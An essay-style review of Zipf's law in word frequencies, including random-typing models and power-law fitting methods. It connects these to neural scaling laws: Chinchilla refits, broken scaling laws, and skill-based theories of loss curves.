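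Words drawn at random from a smooth power law give the same kind of bend. The monkey's text lacks the bend only because its word counts fall into separate clusters, one for each word length, and these clusters keep the same overall pattern in texts of any size. A perfect fit to Heaps' law is therefore not a sign of real language, since the monkey's text fits the law better than Melville's does.

### How closely single books follow the law

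Zipf's formula only roughly describes most books. *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts* (Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral, 2016) fitted three versions of it to 31,075 English texts from Project Gutenberg, an online library. Each version has one adjustable exponent and has to fit all the word counts, from words that occur once to the most common word.

The three versions match for common words but differ for rare ones. In the "exactly n" version, the number of words that occur exactly n times follows a power law. With an exponent of 2, 61% of the different words would occur only once. In the "at least n" version, the power law describes the number of words that occur n times or more, and 50% would occur only once. Mandelbrot derived the third version by assuming independent draws from a population of words that obeys Zipf's law exactly. With an exponent close to 2, nearly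 all the different words would occur only once.

At the usual 5% significance level, the "at least n" version fitted about 40% of the texts, the "exactly n" version about 15%, and Mandelbrot's almost none. About 48% of the texts fitted neither of the first two. If all the texts had come from the "at least n" formula, it would have fitted about 95% of them. The "exactly n" version did slightly better on texts of up to about 13,000 words, but it failed on nearly all texts of more than 100,000.

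A model that reproduced one of these formulas exactly would therefore be wrong about most of the books. This supports Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg's decision to compare random texts with books directly instead of checking whether both fit a formula. Least effort and the other explanations should be tested against books in the same way.

### Rejecting the monkey does not establish least effort

Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg suggest that Zipf's law might be a fundamental law of language, because random texts fail to match real ones. But they did not generate texts from a least-effort model and measure how far those were from the ten books, and they acknowledge that few models of Zipf's law have been rigorously tested for fit. Least-effort texts might also have been dozens of standard deviations off.

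Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone assigns a probability of 20% to random typing, 40% to least effort, and 40% to Simon's model, in which earlier words are repeated. The comparison with the ten books then rules out random typing. If the result is equally probable under the other two explanations, each rises to 50%. Least effort is now more probable than before, but still no more probable than Simon's model.

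Another random explanation remains besides Simon's model. Yan and Minnhagen (2014), in *Randomness versus specifics for word-frequency distributions*, dismiss the monkey as unrealistic but still think that the curve comes from randomness. Their method uses a text's total number of words, its number of different words, and the number of times its most common word occurs. From these it finds the distribution of word counts with maximum entropy, which roughly means the one that assumes as little as possible beyond those numbers. For *Moby-Dick* and the Harry Potter books, the prediction comes close to the real curve. It is also roughly right for shorter extracts, if one treats an extract as the full text with words deleted at random.

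Yan and Minnhagen argue that researchers can learn very little about language from the curve's shape, because so little information is enough to predict it. That seems right, but the method takes its three numbers from the book itself, so it doesn't explain why Melville's vocabulary was as large as it was, or why about one word in 15 was "the".

There is also a positive argument for economy, which doesn't depend on the monkey's failure. Ferrer-i-Cancho (2025), in *On the class of coding optimality of human languages*, starts from two results about optimal codes. If any set of distinct strings will do, the best length for a word grows with the logarithm of its rank. If a reader must also be able to split an unspaced message into words in only one way, the best length grows with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the word's probability. Now suppose that real word lengths follow straight-line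 versions of both rules:

length = A·ln r + B and length = −C·ln p + D

Setting the two equal eliminates length and gives p ∝ r^(−A/C), which is Zipf's law with exponent A/C. Ferrer-i-Cancho reports evidence that Catalan, Spanish and English at least approximately follow both rules.

This is the same step that Miller took, and Ferrer-i-Cancho points out that random typing also satisfies both equations. Languages that satisfy them could be under pressure to shorten words, but satisfying the equations doesn't show that they are. The equations also allow word lengths to be far from the optimum, as long as the gap is linear. In a sample of more than 1,000 languages, the shortest possible average length was about 30% of the actual one under the looser rule and 40% under the stricter one.

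Ferrer-i-Cancho also gives exponents for a varied set of languages, which average 1.13 and range from 0.765 for Thai to 1.442 for Korean. Since random typing can't produce an exponent below 1, the Thai figure is further evidence against it. But the figure doesn't distinguish compression from Simon's model, because both allow exponents below 1.

### Are word lengths evidence of efficiency?

The dispute over function has moved from Zipf's curve to word length. Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson reported in 2011 that a word's average surprisal predicted its length better than its frequency did in 10 of the 11 languages they examined. Surprisal is −log p, where p is the word's probability given the words before it, and averaging it over the word's occurrences measures how unpredictable the word usually is. They took the result as a sign of efficient communication, because listeners receive information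 at a roughly steady rate if words that carry more information take longer to say.

Ferrer-i-Cancho and Moscoso del Prado Martín (2011) replied in *Information content versus word length in random typing* with a proof that average information content also rises linearly with word length in random typing, even though a monkey typing at random isn't trying to communicate.

Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2013), in *Information content versus word length in natural language*, replied that the straight line was secondary to their main finding, that surprisal predicts word length better than frequency does. Random typing can't produce that result. Its keystrokes are independent, so earlier words don't help predict the next one, and a word's surprisal is −log of its frequency. Neither measure can then predict length better than the other. This reply seems decisive against random typing as an explanation.

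Their broader objection is that random typing shouldn't count as a baseline, because speakers choose from words they already know. If the monkey also had a memorised vocabulary, the link between length and probability would disappear. *The optimality of word lengths* (2022) also objects that random typing is psychologically unrealistic. It adds that random typing is an odd choice for showing what language would look like without optimisation, because Ferrer-i-Cancho and colleagues proved that it is an optimal code.

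Piantadosi and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the monkey gives no reason to doubt theories of efficiency, because an unrealistic process can still be the first hint that many others would produce the same pattern. But their objection does mean that a critic should then find a process that people could plausibly be carrying out.

They also cite an experiment by Mahowald and others in which people completed sentences by choosing between a long and a short form of the same word, such as "chimpanzee" and "chimp". Participants preferred the short form when the context made the word predictable. This is more informative than any correlation across a dictionary, because the experimenters varied the supposed cause, predictability, and the choice of word length changed with it. The experiment doesn't show how much of the vocabulary came about this way.

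### A monkey with sounds and meanings

In 2012, Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson made a related claim, that ambiguity makes communication more efficient. In English, Dutch and German, words with several meanings tend to be short, common and easy to pronounce. Listeners can usually tell from context which meaning is intended, so speakers can save effort by reusing their easiest words. Piantadosi and his co-authors asked what theory other than efficient communication would predict this pattern.

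In *Miller's monkey updated* (2020), Caplan, Kodner and Yang made the monkey more realistic. Their monkey strings together speech sounds instead of letters, choosing each sound based on the previous two, with probabilities learned from a real dictionary. A word ends when the monkey draws an end marker, and a word's frequency is the number of times the monkey produces it. The model then assigns meanings at random. Every word gets one meaning, and each remaining meaning goes to a word chosen with probability proportional to the word's frequency.

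The model has no speaker, listener or context, yet it reproduced every significant correlation between ambiguity and ease that the 2012 study had found in the three languages. This is because a short string of common sounds is likely to come up repeatedly, which gives it more chances to pick up an extra meaning.

Part of this result comes from the set-up. If extra meanings go to words in proportion to their frequency, frequent words are bound to be more ambiguous. The sound patterns also come from real dictionaries, so any efficiency in those dictionaries could carry over into the model. Caplan and colleagues got similar results when the monkey chose each sound independently, which eases the worry about dictionaries but not the one about how meanings are assigned. They still showed that the correlations can arise without any pressure for efficiency, which the 2012 study described as hard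 to imagine.

Caplan and colleagues then compared how English and the monkey's vocabulary grow over time. In this version of the model, each meaning is a point on a square, and a new meaning reuses the word for an existing meaning if the two points are close enough. Otherwise the monkey makes up a word as before. They gave the model 29,060 English words that existed in 1900 and let it add more. Its new words averaged 5.86 speech sounds, while the words English actually gained averaged 7.23. They conclude that a process that does not optimize for efficiency made more efficient words than English speakers did.

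The comparison is not quite fair, because English builds many new words from existing parts, such as riboflavin, one of Caplan and colleagues' examples. This makes the words longer but easier to understand, and Caplan and colleagues acknowledge that their model lacks it. English also did better on another of their measures. Old words that gained new meanings after 1900 were shorter than those that did not, both in English and in the simulation, but the contrast was stronger in English (t = 56, compared with 30 in the simulation, with samples of similar size).

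Because the model has no context, it also can't explain why surprisal predicts word length better than frequency does. Caplan and colleagues ask for direct evidence of how efficiency shapes a vocabulary, but they don't claim to have refuted functional explanations in general. They quote Miller and the linguist Noam Chomsky, who wrote that a null hypothesis like the monkey is "often more interesting to reject than to accept".

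### Noncoding DNA and animal calls

Some researchers have used Zipf's law to test whether an unknown sequence resembles language. In 1994, Mantegna and colleagues applied this test to DNA, comparing coding regions, which specify proteins, with noncoding regions, which do not. They counted short strings of DNA letters as words and fitted an exponent to their rank curves. The exponent was 0.286 for coding regions and 0.386 for noncoding regions, and they gave 0.57 for natural languages. They concluded that noncoding DNA was more like a language than coding DNA, and both *Science* and *Scientific American* reported the result.

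Niyogi and Berwick (1995), in *A Note on Zipf's Law, Natural Languages, and Noncoding DNA Regions*, called this conclusion far-fetched. On the paper's own figures, the two kinds of DNA are closer to each other than either is to language, and none of the exponents is near Zipf's value of 1. Mantegna and colleagues had cited noncoding DNA's lower entropy as a second resemblance to language. Niyogi and Berwick replied that this adds no evidence, because a steeper rank curve already implies lower entropy.

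Their main argument was that very simple processes pass the same test. One of their examples is a loaded die with M sides, on which side i comes up with probability proportional to 1/i. If each side stands for a word, the rolls follow Zipf's law exactly. The law is built into the die, so the example doesn't explain it, but it shows that a sequence can follow Zipf's law exactly and have no grammar.

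Another example does have a grammar, though a tiny one. It has four words and produces only eight sentences, with these probabilities:

| Sentence | Probability |
|---|---|
| w₁ | 2/12 |
| w₁ w₂ | 1/12 |
| w₂ w₁ | 3/12 |
| w₃ w₁ | 2/12 |
| w₃ w₂ w₁ | 1/12 |
| w₄ w₁ | 1/12 |
| w₄ w₂ w₁ | 1/12 |
| w₄ w₃ w₁ | 1/12 |

The word w₁ appears in every sentence, w₂ in half of them, w₃ in a third and w₄ in a quarter, so the frequencies are again exactly proportional to 1/rank. Someone who had only the word counts could not tell this grammar from a four-sided die. Unlike human languages, neither process can nest phrases to arbitrary depth.

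Niyogi and Berwick also report a suggestion from Chomsky that cutting English text at the letter "e" instead of at spaces produces strings that fit Zipf's law better than real words do. A closer fit might then mean that noncoding DNA is more random than coding DNA and less like language, which would reverse the original conclusion.

Some similar claims about animals have a more basic problem. Ferrer-i-Cancho notes that several researchers reported Zipf's law in units of dolphin sound and in the calls of a songbird, the warbling vireo, because their plots showed straight lines. But only the frequency axis of those plots was logarithmic, so a straight line means an exponential decline, not the power law that Zipf's law requires. Other studies have found Zipf's law in dolphin whistles. Random typing can't explain those results, because whistles depend on earlier, non-adjacent whistles. That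 still doesn't make the whistles a language, for the reasons Niyogi and Berwick gave.

### Piantadosi's case for other evidence

Piantadosi tried Chomsky's way of dividing text on a large collection of American English, and it produced a near-Zipfian curve, with some deviations from the usual shape. Nobody stores the resulting strings in memory or chooses them to save effort.

In his 2014 review, he therefore looks for other facts about word frequencies that an explanation should cover. One is that they depend on meaning. For a standard list of basic words such as "mother", frequencies are strongly correlated across 17 languages. On a logarithmic scale, the frequencies in one language account on average for about half of the variation in another. Number words follow their own power law in English, Russian and Italian, with frequency falling roughly as the inverse square of the number. Random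 typing does not explain either pattern, because the words it produces have no meaning.

The least-effort explanation has other problems. In Ferrer i Cancho and Solé's 2003 model, the Zipf curve comes from the way a language divides meanings among its words. But Piantadosi finds near-Zipfian curves among the names of the months, planets and chemical elements, where speakers have little choice about what each word covers. He also finds them among taboo words, which refer to more or less the same thing. He adds that nobody had independently tested the model's assumptions about effort, including the assumption that people need to express every meaning equally often.

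Piantadosi also ran an experiment with words that no language could have optimised. He asked 25 people to write at least 2,000 words each, continuing a story in which eight creatures, with names such as Wug, Plit and Blicket, climb out of a crashed spaceship. The instructions didn't make any creature more important than another, yet the average frequencies of the eight names followed a near-Zipfian curve. He warns that the curve might come from averaging over people. Eight names are also too few to judge its shape well.

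If the result holds up, it favours something like Simon's model, in which a writer who has just mentioned the Wug is more likely to mention it again. Piantadosi doesn't think this is a full explanation, since people usually repeat a word because they are still on the same topic. He suggests that human memory, which researchers have separately described with power laws, may explain the curve, but he says this hypothesis needs much more work. He argues that to choose between the many derivations of Zipf's law, researchers would have to test each theory's assumptions directly and use the theory to predict something other than the law.

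## Testing whether the curve is a power law at all

Theories of Zipf's law assume that word frequencies follow a power law, and for a long time researchers mostly checked this by eye. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, set out a stricter procedure and applied it to 24 data sets, including the words of *Moby-Dick*. Their procedure works for distributions, but loss curves need other tests, which are weaker.

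### Why a straight line is weak evidence

The traditional method, which dates back to Vilfredo Pareto's work on wealth at the end of the 19th century, is to sort the data into a histogram, plot it on logarithmic axes and fit a straight line by least squares. Clauset and colleagues tried it on 10,000 values drawn from a power law with an exponent of 2.5. The fitted line gave an exponent of 1.5 for whole numbers and 1.39 for continuous values. The usual error formula put the uncertainty at 0.1 or less, so someone who didn't know the true exponent would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

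One problem is that, on a logarithmic scale, a bin holding one value counts as much in the fit as a bin holding thousands. The far end of the tail consists almost entirely of bins with one value or none.

A straight line also doesn't distinguish a power law from other distributions. When Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, all three plots looked roughly straight. Many researchers measure fit with r², the share of the variation that the line accounts for. A low r² would be evidence against a power law, but r² is rarely low whatever the true distribution, so a high value is only weak evidence for one.

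### Fitting the tail

The replacement for the fitted line is maximum likelihood, which picks the exponent that makes the observed data most probable. For n continuous values x₁, x₂ and so on, all at or above a minimum x_min, the answer is

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(xᵢ/x_min)

For example, if ln(x/x_min) averages 0.67, α is 1 + 1/0.67, or about 2.5. The standard error is about (α − 1)/√n. Whole numbers, such as word counts, need a slightly different formula. On the artificial data, this method gave α values of 2.50 and 2.49.

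Few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range, so the analyst must also choose the value x_min where the tail starts. If x_min is too low, the fit includes data that don't follow the power law, which biases the estimate of the exponent α. If it is too high, the fit discards usable data. Clauset and colleagues try each possible x_min, fit α to the data above it, and measure the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of those data and that of the fitted power law. They keep the x_min with the smallest gap.

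Every data set has a best-fitting power law, so the next step is to test whether that fit is good enough. A computer generates a few thousand artificial data sets that follow the fitted power law above x_min and resemble the real data below it. It then fits a new power law to each one, because the real data were also compared with a curve fitted to them, and measures the gap between the data and the curve. The p-value is the share of artificial data sets with a larger gap than the real one. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less.

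A high p-value means only that the data don't rule out the power law. With 100 values or fewer, the lognormal and exponential samples usually passed the test too. The last step therefore compares the power law directly with each alternative distribution, by dividing the probability of the data under one by their probability under the other. A second p-value indicates whether the better fit could be due to chance.

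### What 24 data sets showed

The power law survived the goodness-of-fit test in 17 of the 24 cases. It failed for earthquakes, forest fires, the wealth of the richest Americans, three measures of web traffic and links, and a network of chemical reactions in a bacterium. These are some of the results:

| Data | Exponent α | Values in the tail | Goodness-of-fit p | Power law or lognormal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
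| Words in *Moby-Dick* | 1.95 | 2,958 | 0.49 | Undecided (p = 0.69) |
| US city populations | 2.37 | 580 | 0.76 | Undecided (p = 0.93) |
| Sales of bestselling books | 3.7 | 139 | 0.66 | Undecided (p = 0.79) |
| Wealth of the richest Americans | 2.3 | 302 | 0.00 | Undecided (p = 0.80) |
| California earthquakes | 1.64 | 11,697 | 0.00 | Lognormal (p = 0.00) |

The exponential was easy to exclude in nearly every case, but the lognormal almost never was, because over realistic ranges it is so similar to the power law that only an enormous sample could distinguish them.

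Clauset and colleagues gave word frequencies their highest rating, the only "good" among the 24 data sets, and wrote that none of the alternatives carried any weight. That seems too generous, because their own test could not decide between the power law and the lognormal for words. The same was true for book sales, which they rated "moderate". In both cases the data excluded the exponential and the stretched exponential, which falls more slowly. The main difference is that the test slightly favoured the power law for words and the lognormal for book sales, but neither result was statistically significant.

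The result for words also covers only the tail, which consists of words that occur at least seven times. This cutoff excludes about 84% of the novel's vocabulary. The result doesn't conflict with the many failures in Moreno-Sánchez and colleagues' tests, which covered every word, because the frequent words in a book can follow a power law closely while the rare ones don't.

### What changes for loss curves

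The simulation test works because a power-law distribution determines how much a sample should scatter around it. The formula L = E + A/N^a doesn't specify how far a measured loss should lie from the curve. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the same training run with different random seeds, which they usually can't afford to do. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) uses data in which each point comes from a single run, with one seed for the model's starting values and one for the data.

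Scaling-law fits also tend to use few points. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling, 45 of which quantified a trend with a power law. Of the papers that reported how many points they used for each fit, most used fewer than 50, and some used as few as four. A measured loss is much more precise than a single draw from a distribution, so 50 losses can constrain a curve more than 50 words could, but fitting a formula with five adjustable constants uses up a lot of that information.

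Some researchers get more points to fit by recording the loss at several moments in one training run. These points share the same starting values, training data and settings, so if one is too high, its neighbours probably are too. Fifty points from one run therefore contain less information than fifty from separate runs. When Li and colleagues added such points to their fits, the results only sometimes became more stable.

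Other errors can tilt the whole curve. A learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments made in training, may suit a billion-parameter model but be wrong for a small one, making the small model look worse than it should. Li and colleagues trained models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters and found that fits based on one fixed learning rate could differ dramatically from fits that used the best rate for each model. Barkeshli and colleagues define the loss at a given size as the lowest that any training settings can reach, but nobody can search all the settings. They suspect that a perfect search might even remove the power law in model size, because small models often do badly due to poor training rather than limited capacity.

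### Leaving out the irreducible loss

One error is large enough to see in a calculation. Take a model family whose loss is exactly 1.8 + 480/N^0.35, which is close to the refitted Chinchilla formula with unlimited data. On logarithmic axes, the slope of the total loss at any point is the true exponent multiplied by the excess loss's share of the total:

apparent exponent = a × (L − E)/L

| Parameters | Excess loss | Total loss | Apparent exponent |
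|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.761 | 2.561 | 0.104 |
| 1 billion | 0.340 | 2.140 | 0.056 |
| 10 billion | 0.152 | 1.952 | 0.027 |

The true exponent is 0.35 throughout. As models grow, the irreducible loss makes up more of the total, so the curve flattens.

A researcher who ignored E and fitted a straight line to five models, evenly spaced on the logarithmic axis from 100 million to 10 billion parameters, would get an exponent of 0.058, about a sixth of the true value. The line would have an r² of 0.96, which many people would accept as confirmation. But it would predict a loss of 1.46 for a trillion-parameter model, when the true loss is 1.83 and the floor is 1.8.

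Subtracting a rough guess at E and plotting the rest doesn't solve the problem, because the slope depends heavily on the guess. The slope between the smallest and largest models would be 0.27 with E set at 1.7 and 0.55 with E set at 1.9. For comparison, Hoffmann and colleagues' estimate of E differs from the later refit's by 0.12. Because E and the exponent come from the same fit, an error in one produces an error in the other.

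Barkeshli and colleagues showed the effect in six real models from Pythia, a family of language models all trained on 300 billion tokens of the same text. Leaving out the irreducible loss, E, cut the exponent nearly in half and made the mean squared error almost ten times as large. An extra constant always improves a fit somewhat, and six points are very few, but an improvement that large is hard to attribute to the extra constant alone. They expect a similar correction for the exponent of 0.07 that Henighan and others published in 2020, which was also fitted without E.

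### Refitting the Chinchilla runs

The most closely examined loss data come from the runs that Hoffmann and colleagues used to fit the Chinchilla formula. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered most of these data from a published figure. They found that the optimiser had stopped early and that the paper had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28. At 100 billion tokens, this rounding raises the data term by about 13%.

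The published uncertainty was also far too small. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that sets how fast the best model size grows with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take around 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's team probably had fewer than 500. Hoffmann's team had estimated the uncertainty by refitting the formula to random resamples of their runs. The optimiser stopped early each time, so the constants stayed close to their starting values and the refits gave nearly the same answer whichever runs were sampled.

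The corrected standard errors are about 0.02 for each exponent and 0.03 for E. The estimate of B, the constant in the data term, is 2,085, with a standard error of 1,293. B is much more uncertain than the exponent b because a small increase in b can offset a large increase in B, leaving B/D^b almost unchanged over the range of the data.

Besiroglu and colleagues left out of their main fit the five runs with the least data for their model size, less than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Some of the losses in that part of the plot were up to 70% higher than those of models with similar compute. Barkeshli and colleagues dropped the same five runs and blamed poor optimisation, while Besiroglu and colleagues said the cause was unclear. Dropping the runs is right if they were poorly optimised, but if the formula breaks down when data are very scarce, they are evidence against it, and removing them makes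 the formula look better than it is.

Li and colleagues found another problem with fitting the same data. An optimiser that starts from Hoffmann's published constants ends up at nearly the same constants, even though a full search finds a better fit elsewhere. Anyone checking the published result that way would therefore have confirmed it. Of the 51 papers in their survey, only 28 described how they fitted the curve and 19 provided analysis code. Most reported no meaningful check of the fitted law.

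Better optimisation would not remove all the ambiguity. Mlodozeniec and Frei fitted the Chinchilla formula in the usual way to four published sets of runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla runs. They looked for other constants that fitted at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The extreme curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146.

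Some of that disagreement came from poor optimisation, since the usual method's fitting error was between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible. Mlodozeniec and Frei measured this with an algorithm that splits the possible constants into boxes, calculates a limit on how well any constants in each box could fit, and discards boxes that can't beat the best fit so far. But in an artificial example, two fits within 1% of the lowest possible error still differed by a factor of 75 in compute.

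For some purposes this hardly matters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that Chinchilla's advice on dividing compute between model size and data holds up under various changes to the analysis. The advice depends on the balance between the model-size and data terms, which we can estimate more precisely than the constants themselves.

### Is the Chinchilla formula the right shape?

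Those refits changed only the formula's constants, but Barkeshli and colleagues questioned the formula itself. They repeatedly set aside a random fifth of the Chinchilla runs, fitted the rest, and predicted the held-out losses using the standard formula, a small neural network, and kernel regression, which estimates the loss at a point mainly from measured points nearby. The neural network and kernel regression each had roughly half the formula's mean squared error. On some of the researchers' own data, the formula's error was 30 to 40 times as large as that of either alternative.

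The held-out runs came from the same range as the others, so they test how well a method interpolates, not how well it extrapolates. A neural network also doesn't give an exponent that a theory could explain. But the result shows that losses vary with size and data in a regular way that the formula doesn't capture.

The data exponent may vary with model size, but in the standard formula, changing the number of parameters only raises or lowers the loss curve. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted a separate curve of loss against data for each model size and got exponents from about 0.3 to 0.6, apart from a few outliers. The mean squared error fell to about a sixth of the standard formula's, though much of that improvement is unsurprising because every model size gets its own constants. They also found that the exponents shifted with the range of data they chose to fit, which the usual confidence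 intervals don't take into account, so some of the variation in exponents may be noise.

*Skaling* (2026) presents a formula that lets size and data interact. It raises the sum of the two excess-loss terms to a further power:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^g

With g = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. On a collection of runs named Farseer, the two formulas have nearly the same R², 0.995 for Chinchilla and 0.998 for the new one. But the Chinchilla formula's error is about three times as large when the formulas are extrapolated to bigger models, and more than twice as large when they are extrapolated to more data. In the most distant extrapolation, the two do about equally well. R² is therefore as poor a guide for losses as it is for word counts.

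### Broken and unified formulas

Barkeshli and colleagues compared the power law with an exponential decline towards a floor. Across their experiments, which include models trained on random walks as well as on text, the power law's mean squared error was 50 to 100 times smaller for curves of loss against the amount of data and, with one exception, 5 to 100 times smaller for curves of loss against model size. This is good evidence that loss doesn't fall exponentially, but other alternatives to the power law are harder to rule out. The same was true for distributions, where the exponential was easy to exclude but Clauset and colleagues could not exclude the lognormal.

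Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a curve made of several power laws joined by smooth bends. With one bend, it is equivalent to

L = E + k·x^(−c) × [1 + (x^h/d)^(1/f)]^(−f)

where x is model size, data or compute. When x is small, the square bracket is close to 1 and the excess loss falls with exponent c. When x is large, the bracket shrinks as x^(−h), so the exponent becomes c + h. The bend lies where x^h equals d, and a smaller f makes it sharper. With c = 0.1 and h = 0.25, for example, the exponent would change from 0.1 to 0.35.

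This formula has six constants, compared with three in the ordinary power law, and each further bend adds three more. It includes the ordinary power law as a special case (h = 0), so it can never fit worse. Caballero and colleagues therefore compared formulas by how well they extrapolate, and reported that theirs was considerably more accurate than earlier ones. It can also describe curves that a single power law can't, such as an error that rises for a while before falling again, or performance on arithmetic that improves suddenly after a long delay.

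The 2026 successor, *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues), combines model size, data, training steps, computation at the time of use and settings such as the learning rate in one formula. The formula allows for overfitting, where a model goes over the same data too often and gets worse on new data, and for learning rates that are too high. The paper again reports better extrapolation than the Chinchilla formula gives, but its formula is complex. One component with three inputs and one bend has nine constants, and the full formula adds several components together.

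Clauset and colleagues warned that a family of curves with enough parameters will almost always fit better than a power law. Testing the curves on held-out runs mostly addresses this problem, but it can't locate a bend beyond the largest run, because there are no data there. The length limit in Perline and Perline's Monkey Twitter is hard to detect for the same reason.

If the curve bends, its exponent changes along the way, which also makes the mechanism harder to identify. A theory that derives a single exponent may describe only one stretch of the curve, or only its limit at very large scale.

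### Why a perfect fit would leave the mechanism open

Over the measured ranges, excess loss falls far more like a power law than like an exponential, and a formula for total loss needs a floor. The exponents are less certain. Hoffmann and colleagues cited a theoretical value of about one half for the data exponent, and whether the data contradict it depends on which formula the analyst uses. The refitted exponent of 0.37, with a standard error of 0.02, seems to rule out one half, but Barkeshli and colleagues' separate exponents for each model size, from the same runs, range from 0.3 to 0.6.

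Even if better data removed all doubt that the curve is a power law, that might reveal little about the mechanism, as word frequencies show. The exponent of 1.95 for *Moby-Dick* describes how many words have each count, and it corresponds to a rank exponent of 1/0.95, or 1.05. Miller's monkey, typing at random with 26 letters, has a rank exponent of 1.06, which corresponds to a count exponent of 1.94. The difference between 1.95 and 1.94 is well within the standard error of 0.02. But the monkey's vocabulary is far too large, so random typing is the wrong model of the book despite matching its exponent.

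The same could happen with losses. If two theories both imply the formula with the same constants, more runs of the same kind can't distinguish between them. One theory might imply that the exponent depends on the frequencies of patterns in the training text and would change with a different text, while the other might imply that it would stay the same. The Chinchilla formula has no variable for the kind of text, so researchers would have to train the models again on a different text to test this.

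## Theories that trace the loss curve to power laws in the data

In several theories of neural scaling, the training data already contains a power law, for example in the frequencies of the skills needed to predict text, and training converts it into a power law in the excess loss. Most of these theories use the fact that if the k-th item in a list has a weight proportional to k^(−(a+1)), then the items after the first n have a total weight roughly proportional to n^(−a). The theories differ on what the items are and on how many more of them a model can learn when it gets more parameters or more data.

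### Skills learned from the commonest down

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume that predicting text takes a long list of separate skills, which they call quanta. One skill might be continuing a numbered list, and another might be recalling a particular fact. A model either has a skill or lacks it, and each token depends on only one skill. The k-th most common skill is needed for a share p_k of tokens, where p_k is proportional to k^(−(a+1)). Models learn the most common skills first, and each new skill lowers the loss by the same amount, Δ, on the tokens that need it. After n skills, the excess loss is

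Δ × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) ∝ n^(−a)

A model learns each skill suddenly, but its average loss over all tokens falls smoothly and can fall very slowly. With a = 0.083, the value that Michaud and colleagues use for language models, the most common skill covers about 8% of tokens. A model that has learned a thousand skills still has about 54% of its original excess loss, and one that has learned a million still has about 30%.

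Two further assumptions connect skills to parameters and data. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, then n is proportional to model size N, and the parameter exponent is a. If a model must train on a fixed number τ of examples of a skill to learn it, then the rarest skill it can learn from D examples satisfies D·p_n = τ. That makes n proportional to D^(1/(a+1)), so the data exponent is a/(a+1). The data exponent is always smaller than the parameter exponent because each further skill is rarer than the last and takes more data to learn.

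The published data exponents are mostly higher than Michaud and colleagues' theory predicts. Kaplan and colleagues' parameter exponent of 0.076 implies a data exponent of 0.071, but they measured 0.095. Hoffmann and colleagues' 0.34 implies 0.25, fairly close to their 0.28. Michaud and colleagues noted this in their theory's favour but called the overall evidence too messy to decide the question. Besiroglu and colleagues' refit has since removed that support. Its parameter exponent of 0.35 implies a data exponent of 0.26, but the fitted value is 0.37, and the difference is well outside the margin of error. Barkeshli and colleagues' separate fits to the same runs also give data exponents that are nearly all above 0.26.

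A different assumption about training would reduce the mismatch. In the original model, the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that this assumption usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. In its alternative, the Domino model, optimisers that adapt the size of their updates take about the same time to learn each successive skill. The exponent for training steps then equals the parameter exponent, which is closer to the refitted values. The data are the same in both versions, so the exponent must depend partly on the optimiser.

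### Testing for skills

Michaud and colleagues first built a task made up of separate skills. They trained a small network on 500 subtasks, each of which was to compute whether three particular bits, out of 100, contain an odd or even number of 1s. The subtasks' frequencies follow a power law with a = 0.4. The network learned each subtask abruptly, in rough order of frequency, while the average loss fell along a power law, as the theory predicts. The predicted exponents were less accurate. For training steps, the theory predicts 0.29, but the measured value was 0.45. Michaud and colleagues point out that rare subtasks took less time to learn than expected, but the learning times they report would raise the prediction only to about 0.35.

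This confirms that the mechanism can work on data designed for it, but Michaud and colleagues have little evidence on whether ordinary text consists of such skills. For most tokens, loss fell gradually as model size increased instead of dropping at one size. This is consistent with the theory if most tokens depend on several skills, but they concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation.

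They also tried to count the skills directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and for each one they computed the gradient, which lists how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. They then grouped tokens with similar gradients, on the theory that these tokens use the same part of the network. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing number sequences. When they plotted group size against rank on logarithmic axes, the slope was −1.24. The parameter exponent of 0.083, which they measured across six Pythia models, implies a slope of −1.08.

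They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so they count this as agreement. But slopes between −1.04 and −1.44 would fit any parameter exponent from 0.04 to 0.44, which includes both Kaplan's value and Chinchilla's, so the test was very unlikely to fail. On the artificial task, where the true slope was −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1. The sample also leaves out any skill that the smallest model hasn't learned, and those skills are supposed to explain why larger models do better.

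The exponent of 0.083 is probably too low as well, since it seems to come from a fit to total loss that doesn't account for irreducible loss. Barkeshli and colleagues found that this omission nearly halves the exponent for Pythia models. Doubling 0.083 would make the expected slope about −1.17, which is closer to the measured slope, but with errors this large the improvement means little.

### A learner that only memorises

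The data half of this argument works without any skills or neural networks. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, studied a learner that stores every item it sees, along with the correct answer for that item, and fails only on items it hasn't seen before. If item i turns up with probability θ_i, the chance of failing after n examples is

E_n = Σ θ_i(1 − θ_i)^n

because the item must come up now, with probability θ_i, after failing to come up n times. Items much more common than 1/n have almost certainly appeared already, and items much rarer than 1/n almost certainly haven't. If the probabilities follow a power law with exponent a + 1, the items that are still new have a total probability proportional to n^(−a/(a+1)). This is the data exponent that Michaud and colleagues derived later.

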